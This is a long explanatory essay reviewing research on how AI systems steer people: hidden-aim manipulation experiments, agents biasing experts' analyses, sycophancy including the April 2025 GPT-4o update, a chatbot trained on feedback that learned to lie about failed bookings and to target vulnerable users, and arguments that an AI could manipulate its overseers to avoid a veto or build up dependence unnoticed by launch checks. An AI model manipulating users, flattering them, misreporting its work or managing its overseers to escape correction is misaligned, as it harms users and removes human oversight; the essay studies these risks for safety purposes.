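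The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. The neutral assistant tried to benefit the user. The second had a hidden aim to get the user to prefer a harmful option. The third had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one, and how many afterwards mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

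| Decision | Assistant | Switched to harmful | Switched to best | Mentioned a motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

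A hidden aim raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 62.3 percent with a hidden aim and 35.8 percent with the neutral assistant, which would make the financial gap 27 points instead of 33. No group decided without an assistant, and the neutral assistant led many people to the best option, so the gap includes the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. The decisions were also hypothetical, so bad choices had no real financial or social consequences.

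The psychological tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, but with only about 39 people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The tactics' effect on ratings is less clear. In financial decisions, the assistant with tactics lowered ratings of the best option by 0.84 standard deviations relative to the neutral assistant, compared with 0.59 for the assistant with only a hidden aim. In emotional decisions, the assistant with tactics had the smaller effect, lowering ratings by 0.54 compared with 0.66.

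When the assistant could choose its tactics, it mostly tried to please the user. It tried to make the user feel good in 46 percent of its replies about emotional decisions and 30 percent of those about money, but used guilt in only 5 and 2 percent. This may be why so few people objected. Between 76 and 87 percent of people with a manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 87 to 98 percent of people with the neutral one.

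Sabour and colleagues did not ask people whether they suspected anything, so the last column of the table probably understates suspicion. In the financial decisions, tactics doubled the share of people who mentioned a motive but hardly changed the share of harmful choices. Perhaps people became suspicious too late, or the tactics put some people off and worked better on the rest.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

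*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. The experiments measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often it changed people's minds.

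In one version of the experiment, researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the covert goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards instead of talking to the model. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments measured how much more a conversation influenced people than one-sided text did.

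The team used another language model to count attempts at manipulation in the policy conversations. It searched for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. At least one technique appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given a goal but not told to manipulate.

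On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition. The version with instructions had used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the version with only a goal, but their results did not differ significantly. In the investment task, the version with instructions was better only at strengthening views people already leaned toward. In the supplement task, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did, while the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

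People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations. The appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired, but the model may also have turned to fear because someone was already resisting. None of the techniques was significantly associated with what people then did, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

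Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore a poor way to estimate how much influence a system has. This is also a problem for regulators because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which a count of attempts cannot establish. Results from one setting are also a poor guide to another. The model did best in the investment task and worst in the supplement task, and results in India differed significantly from those in the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

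Participants rated the model's objectivity and helpfulness, but these ratings do not measure whether they suspected a covert goal. They received an explanation only after the experiment, so the results do not show whether a warning would have helped.

Both studies suggest that giving an AI a goal is most of what someone needs to do to steer people with it. They do not need a psychologist, and the conversations need not contain anything that looks like manipulation.

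### Experts who followed a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by giving 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what, a task to do with Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

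Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the four choices involved in the analysis, each with two defensible options. For example, the analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option. It was also instructed not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

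The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. The paper's main estimate is the 72-percentage-point difference between the two results of the coin toss. About 86 percent of analysts chose option A when the agent favoured A, and about 14 percent chose it when the agent favoured B. Because the study compares these two opposite leanings, the estimate doesn't require guessing what the analysts would have chosen alone. If the four choices were independent, the agent's option would be chosen all four times in about 55 percent of cases (0.86⁴), compared with 6 percent by chance.

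A coin toss also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. The agent's leanings on the four earlier choices, however, correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent.

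If it holds up, an AI could steer people in a way that is hard to see. The minister's assistant could lead the minister to support the data centre without recommending it, by favouring a count of construction jobs over permanent ones, or by comparing the region with a poorer neighbour instead of a richer one. This works only when such choices change the answer. If the data centre looks like a bad investment on every reasonable measure, an honest assistant can't make it look good by choosing among them.

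The effect was far larger than in the political persuasion experiments, probably in part because the analysts often had no opinion to change. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77 percent of decisions, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

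None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. Afterwards, more than half of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. They may not have been fooling themselves, since they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and someone who accepts a good argument can fairly use it afterwards. But a reader of their reports could not have known that a coin toss had settled most of the analysis.

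The analysts also had good reasons to trust the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI contained serious errors in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But getting the code right is no evidence that the agent is right about whether large farms should count for more than small ones. People may trust an assistant because it excels at work they can check, then extend that trust to questions no one can check.

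The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used one task with invented data, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that neither experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with 50 participants, only a large difference would have been detectable. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 participants had started.

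Under the definitions used here, this was manipulation, because the agent had a hidden aim. But every argument it gave was honest and open to inspection, so it was also very close to ordinary persuasion. Even without a hidden instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The minister's assistant would probably also favor some options, even if nobody had tried to make it do so.

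### Why warnings may not help

None of these experiments tested whether warning people about hidden aims helps. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that people warned about biased AI are no better at avoiding its effects. It also describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for comments on grant proposals and is not worried about its influence, because her "mind is active".

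One likely reason is that a general warning leaves out the size and direction of the bias. A minister who knows that the assistant exaggerates the data centre's benefits by 10 million can subtract that amount, but knowing only that it may be biased is not enough to decide whether to lower the figure, raise it or leave it alone.

Changing how the assistant works may be more useful. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Analysts can also write down which way they lean before they ask. None of these measures requires guessing the direction of the bias, but having an opinion first seems to offer limited protection, given the 60 percent who switched sides.

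### Flattery

An AI model can flatter users without any hidden aim, because training can unintentionally teach it to agree with them and praise them. Researchers call this tendency "sycophancy". The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes studies in which people asked for advice about a conflict with someone. Sycophantic answers made people like the assistant more and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair their relationship with the other person.

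If the minister quarrels with an experienced official and the assistant agrees that the official was unreasonable, the minister may consult the assistant more and the official less. The minister then loses someone who could have noticed a padded budget. Although no one planned this, it makes the minister easier to steer later.

An AI can flatter users more when it has information about them. The Scholarly Kitchen reports a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test whether five models agreed with users more when given that information. They often did. For three of the models, the largest increase came from a condensed profile of the user, like one an assistant with memory might keep. One model showed no significant change, so developers can apparently avoid at least some of the problem. Personal data added little to an AI's ability to win arguments, but it may have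 a larger effect on how much the AI agrees with users.

Telling a model not to flatter people does not reliably stop it. Gabriella Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns of conversation from a trial in which GPT-4o helped people think about their careers. The model followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter, and almost never challenged them, despite instructions to do so gently. Users could not notice that the model was breaking this last rule, because a missing challenge leaves no trace in a conversation.

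The trial compared the model with the same programme delivered as a written survey. People who talked to the model ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful, so the praise did not make them confident. Harari links this result to pressure. The survey asked for each decision once, while the model asked again when people hesitated, and those it pressed most were the most doubtful at the end. The cause could partly run the other way, since people with more doubts would hesitate more and be asked again more often. In any case, this was influence rather than control, because none of the model's instructions called for moving people in that direction.

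### Attachment

Emotional attachment makes people less likely to stop using a system that steers them, because they would lose a relationship as well as a tool. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has studied attachment, deception and persuasion in trials involving almost 100,000 people (Gausen, 2025, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*).

In the studies that followed people over time, participants increasingly sought companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Gausen compares this with addiction. Wanting something and liking it normally rise and fall together, so somebody who enjoys a television series less each week eventually stops watching. If wanting increases as liking declines, people no longer stop when they are disappointed, which removes one of the ordinary limits on a bad adviser's influence.

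The comparison with addiction may be too strong, since people also open their email more often than they enjoy it. But falling enjoyment counts against the simplest defence of AI companions, which is that people use them because they like them. It also means that the participants noticed the conversations had become less pleasant, but this did not reduce their desire for more.

The institute also found that people became more attached to AI that made moderate efforts to form a relationship than to AI that made stronger or weaker efforts. If this holds generally, looking only for the most extreme companion products would miss the ones that create the strongest attachment. A friendly office assistant that remembers a birthday and asks how the speech went might be closer to that middle level than an app that declares its love.

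Attachment to an assistant leads to more conversations, which give the assistant more chances to influence the person and learn from the response. It does not by itself steer anyone toward a target. A minister could be very fond of an assistant and still reject its advice about the data centre.

### Signs of lost judgement in real conversations

Laboratory studies cannot show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 1.5 million anonymised conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for what Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* calls disempowering interactions, which reduce people's ability to form accurate beliefs or make value judgements that are really their own. This sense of disempowerment covers a person's judgement but not the power over events at stake in the larger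 scenario.

Signs of distortion by AI were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. Tech Digest reports that one conversation in 1,300 (about 1,150 in the sample) showed signs of "reality distortion", which affects beliefs. One in 6,000 (about 250) suggested "action distortion", in which the AI nudged the user toward a decision at odds with the user's own values. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that some users became emotionally dependent on Claude, but most people who brought it personal questions got useful help.

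Rates per conversation do not show how many people are affected. If someone has 1,000 conversations a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of reality distortion, they have about a 54 percent chance of at least one such conversation. A mild problem would then affect about half of all heavy users each year. But the overall rate would be the same if one user in 130 had such a conversation every tenth time and nobody else ever did, in which case a small group would have a serious problem.

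The study also had no comparison group. Someone who believes in a conspiracy may have believed it before the conversation, and researchers cannot tell from a transcript whether they would have believed it as firmly without Claude. No one was trying to steer these users toward a particular belief or decision, so even the worst cases are evidence of harmful influence, not control.

The users' ratings offered little protection because, according to The Decoder, the people affected at first rated these conversations positively. A user who asked Claude to write a message to an estranged brother might like the draft and rate it as good, then a week later regret sending it.

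## Why an AI would come to steer people

An AI that can steer people will not necessarily do so. In the experiments with hidden aims, the assistants steered people because researchers had told them to. Without that instruction, an AI could come to steer people because its training rewarded behaviour that changes them, or because it has some other goal and the people overseeing it could get in the way. Researchers have produced the first kind of steering in simulations, and a 2025 version of ChatGPT was a mild public example. The case for the second kind rests mostly on argument.

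### Rewards for changing people

Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how often it correctly predicts which article a reader will click. One reader clicks on politics 60 percent of the time and on sport 40 percent of the time, with no pattern. The recommender does best by predicting politics every time, which is right 60 percent of the time. But if each political article at the top of the page makes the reader slightly more interested in politics, the reader may eventually click on politics 90 percent of the time. The same prediction is then right 90 percent of the time, even though the recommender has no more information about the reader than before.

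The AI could also raise its score by driving away people who are hard to predict. If it predicts half its readers with 90 percent accuracy and the other half with 60 percent, its average accuracy is 75 percent. That average rises to 90 percent once the second half stop visiting.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future data in this way. It defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise the system's score, whether or not the system wants anything. The system may still never learn the behaviour. The incentive stays hidden from a recommender that learns from each click separately, for example, because it has no way to connect the article it shows today with the reader being more predictable next month.

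To find out what reveals such incentives, the team had a program play a game against its own previous move. The table shows the program's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its current reward should therefore defect, and programs trained the ordinary way did. The team then trained many programs at once, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the rewards. Programs that had been cooperating scored higher when the selection took place, so copying spread their behavior. Cooperation here stands for anything that gives up reward now for more later, including making readers more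 predictable.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect on a simulated news site. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate and also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. The team had programmed the readers to be influenced by what they saw, so the experiment doesn't measure the size of the effect on a real site. They also tried moving each program between copies of its environment to keep it from benefiting from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the game but not on the news site.

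Rewarding a system for people's approval instead of their clicks raises the question of which approval should count if a person changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first conspiracy video at −100, but once converted he would rate each further one at +100. The total after *n* videos is 100(*n* − 2), so if showing him nothing scores 0, converting him scores higher from the third video onward. The best policy for the system depends on whether it is scored by Bob's judgment before or after his conversion.

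| Whose ratings count | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, if there is time for three or more videos |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even with a single video |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone, but keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |
| Every possible Bob's, all of whom must prefer the result to having no system | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either rewards some unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Limiting how far ahead the system is trained to look doesn't fully solve the problem either. A system that considered only the next video would leave Bob alone, but it would also use clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Training it to look further ahead discourages clickbait but rewards slower kinds of influence. For example,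 Oberman (2026) finds in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that an adviser rewarded for approval gets more reward by building up people's reliance on it, provided it gives enough weight to future rewards.

### Finding the people who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people to get a thumbs-up. They started with a small language model that behaved safely in almost all their tests and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from other language models that simulated users.

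In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of going. In another, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

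Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the second test with only 2 percent of users doing so. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. If the 2 percent approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of good advice, giving everyone good advice gets 98 percent approval, while giving each group the answer it prefers gets 100 percent. The chatbot told the groups apart by cues in the users' backgrounds, and it could still do so when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

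This makes the problem hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice. In its written reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful answers as good for the user, so reading it was not much help.

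The study involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. They tried training the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce much more manipulation than training over one or two. The results are good evidence that training a chatbot for approval can reward manipulation, but not that it produces long-term plans.

More recently, *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, found some of the same pressure in real feedback. Users gave disempowering conversations with Claude a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The paper also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Part of the explanation may be that people do want to defer.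 Competition could add to the pressure. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for audiences.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

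The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company launched the update anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, but managers approved it because users came back to it more often.

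OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The episode shows that rewarding approval can change how a widely used assistant treats people without anybody planning it. People noticed within days, and the company could reverse the change, but they might not have noticed if the model had flattered only the most vulnerable users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so flattering even 2 percent of them would have affected 10 million people.

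OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. By Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, this should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it could reward a model for gradually changing what satisfies them.

Some users' attachment to GPT-4o later helped keep it available, and this did not require the model to plan for its own survival. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when releasing GPT-5, the model's successor, but restored it after some paying customers asked for it back, partly because they liked its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day.

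### People who can stop the system

Rewarding approval gives an assistant a reason to please the minister, but not to get a data centre built. A strategic reason to steer could come with almost any goal. Suppose the assistant's behaviour reliably pushes toward finishing the data centre, which takes five years, and the minister can cancel the project or replace the assistant at any time. Clark calls this power a veto. If the minister uses it with probability *v*, and using it causes an average loss of *L* to the goal, the expected loss is

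*d* = *vL*

If *v* is 10 percent and *L* is 50 on a scale where complete success is worth 100, *d* is 5. Halving the chance of a veto would then gain the assistant 2.5 points.

Clark lists four ways an AI could respond: accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove them. A goal of human welfare rules out removing humanity, but not necessarily managing the few people who can intervene. Clark puts the staff of the leading AI companies and their regulators at roughly 20,000, or about one person in 400,000 worldwide. If the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, manipulating those people counts as a tiny loss that a small gain for everyone else could outweigh.

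Whether this works depends on what the goal counts as welfare. If the goal forbids manipulation outright, or counts everybody as worse off when they lose control of the systems that govern them, having only a few overseers to manipulate no longer helps the AI. Clark accepts both exceptions but expects training to leave such considerations out because they are hard to measure. Manipulating the general public would also count as more harmful under a welfare goal than manipulating a few officials.

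An AI can also lower the chance of a veto honestly. Clark calls it trust when the minister stops checking the assistant because its record is accurate and its advice is good, and capture when the minister stops because the assistant has hidden its mistakes. An observer who sees only that the minister has stopped checking cannot tell which has happened.

Manipulation also has costs. In a simplified version of Clark's calculation, the gain from trying it is

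*q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*)

where *q* is the chance of success, Δ the reduction in expected loss if it succeeds, *c* the cost of trying, *p* the chance of provoking a veto, and *d*′ the loss if that happens. Suppose the assistant has a 50 percent chance of gaining the 2.5 points, the attempt costs 0.25, and a provoked veto would cost 55. The gain is then 1.25 − 0.25 − 50*p*, which is positive only if the chance of provoking a veto is below 2 percent. Good monitoring could therefore make honesty the better strategy even for an AI with no objection to manipulation.

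Clark's argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. The incentive weakens as the risk of a veto falls. If *v* were only 1 percent, *d* would be 0.5, and the assistant could gain at most half a point by influencing the minister. This counts against the idea that an AI would keep increasing its control until people had no power left, if preventing a veto were its only reason.

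### Do different goals lead to the same behaviour?

Clark's argument belongs to a tradition holding that AIs with very different final goals would seek many of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines such a goal more precisely as one that an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue.

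Suppose that switching an AI off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75 percent chance that the best is one of those three, so most goals favour staying on. But developers do not choose goals at random. If they trained systems mainly to shut down when asked, 75 percent would be a poor estimate for those systems. Oberman calls the assumed distribution of goals the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking, citing work by the philosopher David Thorstad, among others.

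The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts the conclusion even for agents with random desires. According to Clark, Gallow found that random desires would bias an agent somewhat toward keeping those desires and leaving its options open, but give no reason to expect it to favour its own survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends this criticism, arguing that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs more specific assumptions about AI systems, possibly including how developers build them.

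Clark replies that the veto argument doesn't depend on random goals. If the data centre takes five years and needs the assistant throughout, switching the assistant off in the second year sets the project back, whatever most other goals would favour. This is a good answer to Gallow, but it assumes that the AI has a lasting goal and acts consistently to achieve it. The argument doesn't apply to an assistant that only answers the question it is given, or to one that could start the project and leave the rest to others.

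Current language models may not have goals of this kind. They often give consistent answers when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes, which could be a sign of goals their developers never intended. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect how models work. Direct encouragement could change the quality of the models' output, but Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences motivate anything. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats convergence as happening only under certain conditions, so researchers need to find out whether real systems meet them.

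### An AI that is unsure of its goal

Suppose the assistant is unsure what the minister wants, and is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to the minister. Acting without asking is worth −10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the minister can tell whether the action is good or bad and blocks it when it is bad, asking first is worth 20 on average. An assistant in this position should not manipulate the minister, because the minister's judgement is useful only if it is accurate.

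If the minister makes the wrong call with probability *e*, asking is worth 20 − 50*e*, which is better than doing nothing as long as the minister is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. But if the assistant becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 39 and asking is worth 39.6 − 40.2*e*. Asking is then better than acting alone only if the minister is wrong less than about 1.5 percent of the time.

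Clark adds that an AI certain of its goal can still value oversight if it expects people to catch mistakes in how it pursues that goal. In both cases, the protection depends on the AI judging its own reliability correctly, so an overconfident AI would stop seeking oversight too soon.

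## How advice can turn into control

Suppose the minister's assistant can only give advice. It cannot sign papers, move money or instruct staff, so nothing happens unless the minister acts on its advice. Researchers have long proposed confining powerful AI like this to make it safe, and they call it "boxing". But a minister who often overrules the assistant in its first month may rarely do so after two years. Oberman describes this worry with a mathematical model in which one message from an adviser can make a person more likely to follow the next.

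### A model of growing reliance

The central quantity in the model is the influence coefficient, ε, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser's messages. If ε is 0.3, the minister does what the assistant recommends 30 percent of the time, and otherwise does whatever the minister would have done anyway. After each message, ε changes by this rule:

ε next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

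Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the message builds new reliance. A plain answer has an η of 0, while a flattering or habit-forming one has a higher η. The factor 1 − ε makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 1. For example, if ε is 0.3, δ is 0.02 and η is 0.1, the next ε is 0.294 + 0.07, or 0.364. If every message has the same η, ε settles at η/(η + δ), which is close to 1 when δ is much smaller than η.

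Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still guarantee regardless of what the adviser says. To calculate it, we hold ε fixed, let the person choose the best plan they can make without using the messages, and assume the adviser then sends the messages that most damage this plan. The measure uses the worst case because it draws on the idea of domination, in which a power to interfere matters even if nobody uses it.

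In the simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy task worth 0. Alone, they would always do the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy one, they get 1 only when they don't follow the advice, so they can guarantee an average of 1 − ε per round. A kind adviser that always recommends the hard task would leave them with 1 every round, but they could still guarantee only 1 − ε, because they could not fully resist if the advice changed.

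### When building dependence pays

In each round, the adviser gives either the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. Its reward is the user's approval. The reliance-building answer lowers approval by *c* now, but a user who relies on the adviser questions it less and rates the same answer higher, so approval rises by α for each unit of reliance, ε.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much future approval counts. Oberman represents this by γ, the value of a unit of approval in the next round compared with one now. We can call γ the adviser's patience, although it depends on things like how long the system keeps information about a user and how far ahead its training counts rewards.

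Starting from an ε of 0, one reliance-building message adds αη to the next round's approval. In each later round, the addition is smaller by a factor of 1 − δ, because reliance fades, and counts for less by a factor of γ. The total is

αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

Building reliance pays if this is more than *c*, which is true when γ is above the threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, so the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. Below it, the adviser does best by always giving the most helpful answer. Above it, the adviser does best by building reliance from the start and then stopping, because each message adds less reliance as the room for growth shrinks. If reliance doesn't fade, the adviser stops building it once ε reaches 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ). The table applies these formulas to a user who starts out ignoring the adviser.

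| Patience (γ) | Later approval gained by the first message, at a cost of 0.1 | ε when building stops | Rounds of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |

The same AI with the same reward could therefore advise people well in short sessions but make them dependent on it in a product that remembers them for years. Tests that use only brief conversations would not reveal this dependence.

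However, the model explains only why an adviser would build influence, not what it would use the influence for. Both kinds of message recommend the easy task only because Oberman sets up the example that way.

A patient adviser can also be a better teacher if it is rewarded for accuracy. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which test results a doctor uses. In its example, the doctor greatly overrates the most informative of three tests. If the doctor learns from a single use, using all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 the first time and none afterwards. Leaving out the misunderstood test gives an error of 0.0925 the first time and 0.09 every time after that. Over three rounds, teaching the doctor is better, with a total error of 0.2525 against 0.2725. Over an unlimited number of rounds, it is better whenever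 the discount factor γ is above 0.64. A patient adviser has more reason to accept worse results at first in order to change how the user decides later, and its reward determines whether the user becomes more skilled or more dependent.

### Launch checks, caps and resets

Suppose a regulator checks the assistant once, at launch, and finds that the minister ignores it, so ε, the share of the minister's behaviour that follows the assistant's messages, is 0. The regulator also confirms that no single message can shift the minister's behaviour by more than the current ε. This second test can never fail, because a message can affect only the share of behaviour that follows messages. But ε can rise after launch. At a patience of 0.99, it would be about 0.90 after 229 rounds, and every message would have passed the second test.

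Oberman proves that nobody can calculate a useful limit on the eventual loss from the starting ε alone, because a patient enough adviser would exceed it. Looking for advice that changes decisions does not solve the problem either, because the assistant could build reliance while recommending what the minister would have done anyway. A navigation app could do the same by suggesting a driver's usual route until the driver stops checking the app's directions.

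A cap keeps ε below a fixed level however long the relationship lasts. A ministry could impose one by choosing 80 percent of decisions at random and having the minister make them without the assistant. This would hold ε at or below 0.2, and in the example with two tasks, the minister could then guarantee at least 0.8 per round. Oberman's general guarantee is weaker. It limits the total loss to the cap divided by (1 − γ)², but the most anyone could lose is 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee is therefore informative only for caps below 1 − γ, which is 5 percent when patience, γ, is 0.95. Under a cap, the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the limit. The cap must also be protected from the adviser's influence, which is difficult if the officials who enforce it use the same assistant.

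A reset returns ε to 0 at regular intervals. Frequent resets can remove the adviser's reason to build reliance, because it loses the benefit before the gains make up for what it gave up. At a patience of 0.95, a reliance-building message at the start of a 15-round session adds 0.097 to later approval, slightly less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up to send it. In a 16-round session it adds 0.102, so building reliance becomes worthwhile. The longest safe session depends on patience, and falls to 11 rounds at 0.99. A reset does not limit influence within a session, so an adviser with much stronger messages could still gain a lot of influence before the next reset.

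But wiping the assistant's memory may not change the minister's habits. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Only some of the AIs could draw on earlier chats. Participants easily noticed the difference, but it had little effect on most outcomes. A real reset might therefore require the minister to spend time away from the assistant, or a different minister to take over.

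Capping how often people follow an adviser, or later resetting their reliance on it, does not undo what it has already steered them into. Suppose the adviser recommends the same irreversible contract every week, and a cap limits a minister to following 5 percent of its advice. If the minister has an independent 5 percent chance of signing each week, the probability of signing within a year is 93 percent (1 − 0.95⁵²). Resetting the minister's reliance afterwards would not cancel the contract.

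### How well the assumptions fit

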